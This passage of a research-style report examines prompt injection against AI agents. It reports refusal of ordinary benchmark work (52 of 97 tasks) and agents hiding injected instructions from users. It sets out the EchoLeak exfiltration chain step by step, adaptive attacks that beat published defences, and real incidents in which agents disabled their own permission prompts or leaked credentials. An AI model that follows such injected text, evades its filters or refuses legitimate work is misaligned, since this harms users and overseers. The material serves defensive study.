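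Bhattarai and Vu reach a similar conclusion with a theorem. If a system decides what counts as an instruction only from the content of the text, some attacker's text has a nonzero chance of passing as an instruction. This result is weaker than it may appear, because that chance could be one in a billion or one in two. Such a system can't guarantee that every attack will fail, but Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can make attacks succeed less often.

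### EchoLeak in five steps

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history, shows how a stranger's text can cause harm. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack as a case study. The attacker has no access to the target company's systems and can only send an employee an email.

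The attacker first places the text where the agent will read it. The email contained instructions for Copilot, but it read as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI assistant. It got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch injected instructions.

The second step is retrieval, which happens when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot searches for relevant material. Until then, the email sits in the mailbox. Aim Labs wrote a long test email covering many common workplace topics, such as leave and onboarding, so that it would match many questions. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, so researchers call the attack "zero-click".

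The employee may have wanted a project summary. Once the email was among the retrieved text, the model also followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information it could access and put that information in an image's web address.

The fourth step is an action that the system authorises. Copilot could not send email by itself, and Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers and blocked the browser from loading images from unapproved sites. Aim Labs found a link format that the filter missed and a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that would forward the request. The browser then loaded the image automatically, as it would any other image in an answer.

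Private information left the company when the Teams service requested the address from the attacker's server, which logged the information contained in the address. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, because the email also instructed the agent not to mention the email.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a demonstrated vulnerability, on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores measure what an attacker could have done.

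Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, and the browser contacted only an approved address. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected files. The Tymshare user reached the billing file the same way. A list of Copilot's tools would not have revealed the danger, because the data left through the window that displayed its answers. Reviewing an agent's tools can therefore miss some of the ways data can get out.

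Data can also leave from the provider's servers. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email could carry hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit an attacker's web address. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's browser and their company's device monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* does not count it as evidence of attacks on real users.

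### Deceiving a model and deceiving an employee

An attacker who sends an employee a fraudulent email needs a story that the employee will believe, and may have to find out who the employee's manager is, which invoices are due, or how the company words its requests. The EchoLeak attacker needed an email address and almost no information about its owner. They did not have to know which secrets existed, because the model would select the most sensitive ones. They did need to know a lot about Copilot's classifier, link filter and browser rules. That knowledge is hard to acquire, but it applies to every company that uses the product, whereas research on one employee is of little use against another.

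An employee may also become suspicious, refuse, and warn colleagues. A model can refuse an injected instruction too, but it may also refuse harmless work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary benchmark tasks, with no injected text present at that stage. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. A model that accepts an injected instruction may also help conceal it, as Copilot did by leaving the email out of its answer, so the warning has to come from somewhere else. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

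Copies of a model are more alike than any two employees because they share the same parameters, so a text that redirects one copy will probably redirect others in similar circumstances. But it may not work on every copy, because models usually choose their words partly at random and each copy processes the text alongside different requests and documents. The same email might therefore work in one mailbox and fail in another. EchoLeak shows that many organisations can share a vulnerability, but not that a single email would have succeeded in all of them. Ravia believes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack, so any organisation using Copilot was probably at risk. Shared software also helps defenders, since Microsoft protected every customer by changing its own servers, whereas a company cannot correct all its staff with a single change.

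Injected text normally affects an agent only while it remains in the model's context, but many agents store notes for later sessions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that malicious text can enter this memory, spread to other agents and influence decisions long after its source has gone. A deceived employee may also hold a false belief for months but will usually drop it once a colleague explains the fraud, whereas an agent's stored entry has to be found and deleted.

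### The condition for data theft and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an agent must have before injected text can make it send private data to an attacker: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. On the day the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot became public, Willison (2025) described it as another instance of the trifecta.

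The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that manages email. Its owner could let it process messages only from trusted senders, limit which parts of the inbox it can read, or let it write only to approved recipients. Each restriction reduces the risk but makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that ignores messages from unknown senders cannot answer new customers.

The three-part condition covers theft of data but not other harm. A dishonest customer who persuades the refund agent to pay out $2,000 does not need to read anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is broader. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session:

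- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse injection. The refund agent breaks it because it reads customers' messages, has access to their records and issues refunds. The shop could remove the first property by having the worker type in the order number and amount, so that customers' text never reaches the agent, or remove the third by having the agent draft refunds for the worker to issue.

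An agent that follows the rule can still be manipulated. For instance, if it reads public web pages and posts messages, an attacker may be able to make it post a malicious link. The rule also applies to only one session at a time. An agent might read a stranger's web page on Monday, save a note about it, and open private files on Tuesday with that note in its context. Unless the system treats the note as untrusted input, neither session appears to break the rule.

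### CaMeL: planning without the untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise all the job applicants in a database and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One model, the planner, receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.

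The other model reads the records and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before every tool call. If an applicant's record contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider, the summarising model might copy that instruction into the summary, but the program has no step that sends email.

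This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible, and untrusted data cannot add new ones. Untrusted data can still affect which planned branch the program takes. If the refund agent's program pays whenever a complaint describes damaged goods, a customer can get a refund by lying about the damage. Untrusted text can also make the summary false. The company's rules can block some harmful values, such as a recipient who isn't allowed to see private data, but someone has to write those rules.

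The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the applicant task to a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They placed in the database an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes such data through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot see.

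CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate of five models by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on another benchmark, AgentDojo, as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues found a substantial loss on their own multi-agent version of AgentDojo, so this may not hold for teams of agents.

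Much of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has run, so developers must document every output's format in advance. Operating a computer through its screen is harder still, because the planner has to anticipate what each window will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives an average of 4.9 tool calls for AgentDojo plans and 19.8 for computer-use plans. The computer-use average rises to 41.1 when the planner adds checks around each action. Without those checks, an early mistake carries through to later steps, and the agent succeeds only at short jobs such as changing a font size.

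### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced the action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, take a different approach. Any text may influence the agent's plan, but each additional author can reduce what the agent is allowed to do. The system records who wrote every piece of information the model receives. Before an action with an outside effect, software independent of the model checks the permissions of everyone whose information influenced it. Let DC be the set of those people, and let P(u, a) mean that person u may take action a. The main rule is then

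permit a only if P(u, a) holds for every u in DC.

If the system does not know who wrote an input, it refuses the action. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from Ben's report. Both influence the update, so both must have permission to make it. If the agent reads a stranger's document and then tries to create an event, the system refuses because the stranger lacks permission to create events, whether or not it recognises the document as an attack. David C's article mentions a simpler version, in which a model that processes someone's information keeps only that person's privileges.

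An agent that reads a stranger's document may lose permission to take a sensitive action afterwards, so the order of its work matters. If the action does not depend on the document, the agent can act first and read the document later.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action covered by the rule will exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it, if five assumptions hold. All such actions must pass through the check, the record of influence must be complete, and the software must apply the rule correctly. The software must also confirm, when an action executes, that neither the action nor the permissions have changed, and the set of authors must be known and not empty.

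They think the most contestable assumption is that the record is complete. A trusted employee might paste a stranger's text into a new document that lists only the employee as its author. An attacker who controls a message relay can influence the agent without writing anything, by passing on one colleague's message and suppressing another's.

The proof does not rule out all harm, even if every assumption holds. An action of a permitted kind can still have an unsafe amount or recipient, although Conflux can check these separately. The proof also excludes messages and other disclosures, so it does not rule out a leak like EchoLeak.

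Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have not measured how many fewer tasks agents would complete under the rule, because their AgentDojo runs only read data and took no actions that the rule would govern. The rule could block many tasks in customer service. A customer has no permission to issue refunds, so the rule, applied strictly, would block any refund the agent proposes after reading the customer's complaint. The shop could in theory delegate a limited permission to the customer, but Conflux does not yet support delegation in operation. CaMeL would allow the refund but leave the shop exposed to false complaints.

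### Is injection a problem of authorisation or of training?

*Bounded Agents* argues that the harm from prompt injection is a problem of authorisation as well as model resistance. The proposed system keeps a signed record of each session outside the model's control and refuses combinations of actions that the company has prohibited. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send external email, but not both in the same session. The system also compares each action with the task declared at the start.

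Xabier Muruaga tested his system on the assumption that the model had already been compromised. In 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to steal data or money succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the system, depending on the setting, and in none with it. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the system blocked all 544 attempted data thefts.

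The system was much less effective when a single permitted action could cause the harm. In InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm cases, 60.4 percent of the attacks still got past it. The system also needed a complete list of prohibited combinations to prevent theft, and leaving out one pair allowed 39.9 percent of the InjecAgent thefts. Task completion on AgentDojo fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions.

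The alternative is to make models less likely to follow injected text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers fine-tune their models to prioritize security, and some define which instructions should prevail when a developer's instructions conflict with a stranger's. There is some evidence that newer models resist injection better. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 injected cases per model without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5.

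These figures don't isolate the effect of training against injection, because the models differ in many other ways. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1 percent of the attacks, but it completed fewer than 28 percent of ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score does not show that it is immune to stronger attacks that adapt to the model. Large-scale adversarial testing has found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

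*Conflux* gives two arguments for why neither approach is enough by itself. Suppose a model receives the same text and the same request twice, but a colleague wrote the text the first time and an attacker wrote it the second. A defence that relies only on the model has no information to distinguish the two cases, so it must either allow the attacker's action or refuse the colleague's. This supports Muruaga's case for checks outside the model, which can use a record of who wrote the text.

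If an agent is permitted to take two actions and the user wants only one of them, a permission check will still allow both. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded in Muruaga's AgentDojo test, the attacker's calendar entry or change to a scheduled payment belonged to the same class of action as the user's task. The refund agent has the same weakness because it must be able to issue refunds. Preventing injected text from making it refund the wrong order within its limits depends on the model resisting the injection or a person reviewing the refund.

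## How often prompt injection works, in tests and in deployed systems

Permission checks cannot stop an agent from misusing an action that its task requires, so the remaining risk depends on how often the model follows injected text. Published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90 percent, and two tests of the same model can differ by almost that much. Much of the variation comes from what each test counts as a successful attack and how hard the attackers tried.

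### How a test is scored

A typical test gives the agent an ordinary task, hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent carries it out. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. AgentDojo, released in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) explains that AgentDojo's checks inspect the state of the simulated environment after each run. An agent that promises to transfer money but never calls the payment tool therefore counts as having resisted the attack.

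An attack success rate means little without the rate at which the agent completes its ordinary work. Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on 100 genuine complaints and 100 that contain hidden instructions. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but issues no refunds. An agent that settles 95 of the genuine complaints and follows the hidden instructions in two of the others may be the better choice, depending on how much harm those two attacks do.

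Tests also differ in whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed test reuses attacks written in advance, often against older models. An adaptive attacker studies the defence or watches the agent's behaviour, then rewrites the injected text. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, so many researchers have used them to show that a new defence works. AgentDojo's standard attacks have been used this way, but a real attacker has no reason to stick to wording that defenders have already seen.

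### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own restrictions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

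The researchers looked for working attacks in several ways. In one method, a language model generated variations on an attack, a program scored the results, and the best versions were used to start the next round. In another, they trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences only change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, and the search method more than 95 percent. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate on the same benchmark rose from 2 percent with the fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search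 method.

Separate filters that scan text for attacks did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. One attack that got past a filter was a note about company policy that told staff to log every calendar change by deleting a particular file. A filter without access to the company's policies would detect nothing hostile in the note.

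MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags the results as containing an injection. The search method beat MELON in 76 percent of cases when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked. The rate rose to 95 percent when the attacker did know, because the attacker added a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the injected instruction.

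Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had ample computing power and let the search method see each filter's confidence score, which is more help than most criminals would have. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. The study therefore does not imply that 90 percent of attacks on deployed agents would succeed, but it does show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is poor evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

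### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). With ten attempts the chance is slightly under 10 percent, and an even chance takes 69. A hundred emails cost almost nothing to send, so a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection.

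Measured figures show that real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, repeatedly attacked Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

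| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

The measured rates are lower mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2 percent of the time in half of an agent's tasks and never in the rest, for an average of 1 percent. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker will have succeeded in about 87 percent of the vulnerable tasks, or 43 percent of all tasks. If attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time in every task, that figure would be 63 percent.

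An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, but a defender may block the sender or repair the flaw after the first few failed attempts. How well an attacker can improve depends largely on what they can see. Competitors in a public test read the agent's reply, whereas the sender of the EchoLeak email would have known only whether a request reached their server.

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, sending 100 texts to one company and sending one text to 100 companies both produce one success on average, but the likely number of victims differs. With 100 texts sent to one company, there is at most one victim, and the chance that at least one text works is about 63 percent if the attempts are independent. One text sent to 100 companies that use the same model may work at none of them or at many, because they share the model's weaknesses.

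### The public competitions

The largest competition by number of attempts took place in March and April 2025. Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their written policies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

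About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent, but the paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7 percent. The paper divides by user sessions instead of attempts, which probably explains most of the gap. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 percent. The difference was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections succeeded 36.8 percent of the time and direct attacks 4.2 percent. These results support focusing defenses on text that arrives through tools, though direct attacks still matter where an agent serves the public with a company's permissions. In one example, a user persuaded an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records.

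The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack made the models break policy in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios. After ten attacks, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of them.

A later competition on the same platform, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect injection and added a concealment requirement. A successful attack had to trigger the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, where a user might otherwise notice it. For example, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary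 of urgent mail.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with ordinary software tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8 percent, followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen, at 3.1 percent, and coding agents, at 2.5 percent. The organisers tested the models themselves, most with extended reasoning switched off.

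Only 0.5 percent of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. A company whose agent does only one job would want to know whether that job is among the vulnerable scenarios, and it can't learn that from an average over all attempts.

Contest participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. But the rates also count many failed experiments, which lowers them. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded. A criminal who develops an attack in private and sends only the finished version will succeed at a higher rate than someone whose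 drafts all count.

Attacks on one company's model often worked on another's. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, which succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against every other model tested. Attacks that had broken only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Buying agents from different suppliers therefore gives limited protection against a skilled attacker.

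Machines may now be better than people at finding prompt injection attacks. In the 2025 study of defences, human participants together succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. But OpenAI later built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13 percent. If criminals obtain similar tools, success rates from human competitions will understate the threat.

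### GrantBox: real tools, no added defences

Most of these tests use simulated tools. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GrantBox, a test environment built around ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email, files and code. The tools use real permissions, but they run inside an isolated container that the researchers can reset, so the tests put no outside party at risk.

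The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests, each needing 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each given a plausible reason. For every ordinary request, they picked five malicious ones at random and inserted them into material the agent would read, which made 500 cases. They tested four models on these cases in two ways of working, for 4,000 tests in all. The agents had no defences beyond the models' own training.

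The attacks succeeded in 84.8 percent of cases on average. The rate was 90.6 percent when an agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last, and 79.1 percent when it wrote a complete plan first, probably because it could check new instructions against the plan. DeepSeek-v3, however, did slightly worse with a plan. This kind of planning is a much weaker defense than CaMeL's, since the agent could still depart from its plan after reading the injected text.

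In GrantBox, GPT-5 followed 90.2 percent of the attacks when it worked step by step. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the same model carried out the harmful action in only a few percent of attempts. The plausible wording of GrantBox's attacks and the lack of any requirement to conceal them may each account for part of the gap. The competition's figure also includes thousands of failed attempts by beginners. The GrantBox paper does not explain how it decided that an attack had succeeded, which makes the two results harder to reconcile. It does show that real tools and permissions don't by themselves make a model more careful.

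### The newest system cards

Developers' own results have improved quickly. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which TechFeed describes as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent of the time with up to 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic and its partners had replaced the older benchmark because Claude models already had near-perfect scores on it.

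The most striking result concerns browser agents, which read pages written by strangers all day. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The result applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, and another company's browser agent may use the same model with different tools and filters. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 or 2 percent. (At 2 percent, 129 independent trials would produce no success about 7 percent of the time.)

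Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. Anthropic ran the coding and computer-use agent tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. However, the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

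OpenAI added prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6 to its system card in the summer. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05 percent of the time, while attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77 percent of the time. TechRepublic cautions that neither number is the probability of a breach in a working system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

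A buyer cannot directly compare OpenAI's 3.77 percent with Anthropic's 0.2 percent, because the attacks and settings differ. VentureBeat compared what the developers had published about slightly older models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported results for repeated attempts in several of them. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

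The success of prompt injection can depend more on the setting than on the model. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6 percent of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts, and Anthropic's safeguards reduced this only to 57.1 percent.

Gray Swan now tests many developers' models the same way and publishes the results. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks will succeed, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3 percent, with the Claude models close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 percent for Kimi K3.1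 Pro. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable. A company that chooses one to save money or keep its data in-house may face far more injection risk, even if it gives the agent the same permissions.

### Flaws, attempts and victims in deployed products

A test's success rate does not measure how often attackers harm anyone. Kumar and colleagues count harm as realised only when a real party suffers a real consequence, so they classify EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realised. Most of the well-known cases can be sorted by the same distinction.

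Many of them are vulnerabilities that researchers reported and developers fixed. In August 2025, for example, Microsoft fixed a flaw that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found in GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. Text in a project could make the agent edit its own settings file so that it stopped asking the user before running commands. The agent needed write access to the project to do its job, and the settings file was inside the project.

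Other real attempts have no known victim. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. The same month, an outsider inserted an instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the instruction from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The release had reached users' computers, and the error may have been all that protected them.

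Cases with a victim are harder to find. The clearest one involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report. The sorting agent read each report's title and could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could put an instruction in the title that made the agent install software of the attacker's choice.

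The sorting agent held none of the tokens that Cline used to release software, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the automated release workflow, which held them. An attacker could plant files in the cache, and when the release workflow loaded them, the planted code could copy the tokens. A review of the sorting agent's own permissions would have missed this route.

Khan published his findings on 9 February 2026. Cline removed the sorting agent soon afterwards, but one release token remained valid. On 17 February someone who had probably obtained the token by the route Khan described used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The only difference from the real version was that it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking.

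The package stayed available for about eight hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The known damage was an unwanted agent, OpenClaw, on up to a few thousand machines and the work of removing it. OpenClaw is not malware, and no one reported stolen data or money. However, the attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

Attackers did more damage when they stole credentials from users of Nx, a popular tool for building software, although injection played a smaller part. In August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx that searched developers' computers for installed AI agents, including Claude Code and Gemini. The malware started these agents with their permission prompts switched off and told them to look for files likely to contain keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted the data it had collected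 to GitHub, where the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid access tokens.

Here the attacker's malware was already running with the developer's permissions and gave the agent instructions directly. It also gathered tokens by ordinary means, so it is unclear how much of the loss the agents caused.

There may be few victims because criminals still have easier methods, such as stolen passwords. Some victims may also not know they were attacked. An attack that meets Dziemian and colleagues' condition leaves nothing unusual in the agent's reply, so a company that finds its data for sale a year later may never connect the loss to an email that an AI assistant summarised.

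### Employees and phishing

The nearest human equivalent of prompt injection is phishing, in which a fraudulent message persuades an employee to click a link or give up a password. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group. They compared employees who received different kinds of training with others who received none.

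People are evidently also vulnerable to repeated attempts and to the right wording. About 10 percent of employees clicked on a phishing link in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had done so at least once. Only 1.8 percent fell for a request to update an Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percent.

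The 10 percent click rate can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 0.5 percent or GrantBox's 84.8 percent to judge whether agents are safer than employees, because the rates measure different events. An employee who clicks may still close the page, decline to enter a password or call the security team. In the agent tests, a success means that the agent has already taken the harmful action.

The attempts also differ. The researchers sent the hospital's employees messages written in advance and did not revise them for people who ignored them. Competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and repeatedly rewrote their attacks, and every failed draft lowered the success rate. The click rate is also an average over thousands of people who differ in caution and workload, while the agent's rate comes from one model in a few dozen artificial situations.

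An agent may also be exposed to more attacks than an employee. An employee deletes many messages unread, whereas an agent with access to the mailbox may process all of them, along with web pages and shared files that no employee would open. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk for agents that handle thousands of outside inputs a day. To compare the two fairly, the shop would have to send the same hostile complaints to its support staff and its refund agent, give both the same refund limits, and count the money each paid out.

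## Confident error: measurements and losses in production

An agent can also cause a loss when nobody is attacking it, by misunderstanding a request or the system it is working on. Suppose a customer of the online shop has two open orders, and the worker types "refund this customer". The refund agent might pick the wrong order and either pay the refund immediately or point out that there are two orders and ask the worker to confirm. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, but the shop loses money only in the first.

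The wrong payment made without warning is a confident error. The term describes the agent's behaviour, not whether it feels certain. The rate of confident errors depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often it flags its mistakes. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it may be no better at flagging the ones that remain. Any safeguard that sends doubtful cases to a person depends on the agent flagging them.

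### Calibration and expected calibration error

Researchers test whether a model's doubt is informative by asking it for the probability that an action or task will succeed and comparing its answers with the results. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 80 percent of the actions it rates at 80 percent succeed.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the standard formula. It sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate, and weights the difference by the number of predictions in the bin, n:

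ECE = Σ (n / N) × |success rate − average confidence|.

Suppose the refund agent states its confidence in 100 refunds, and the shop later checks them all.

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Correct refunds | Success rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, which means that the agent's confidence differs from its success rate by 12 percentage points on average. Here confidence is always the higher of the two, so the agent is overconfident.

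A low ECE does not make the stated confidence useful. An agent that gave every refund the same 69 percent would have an ECE of zero, because 69 of the 100 refunds were correct, but the shop could not tell which ones to check. Researchers also measure discrimination, often with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

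### Confidence before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Each task required changing an existing software project, on average 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and hidden tests determined whether each solution worked.

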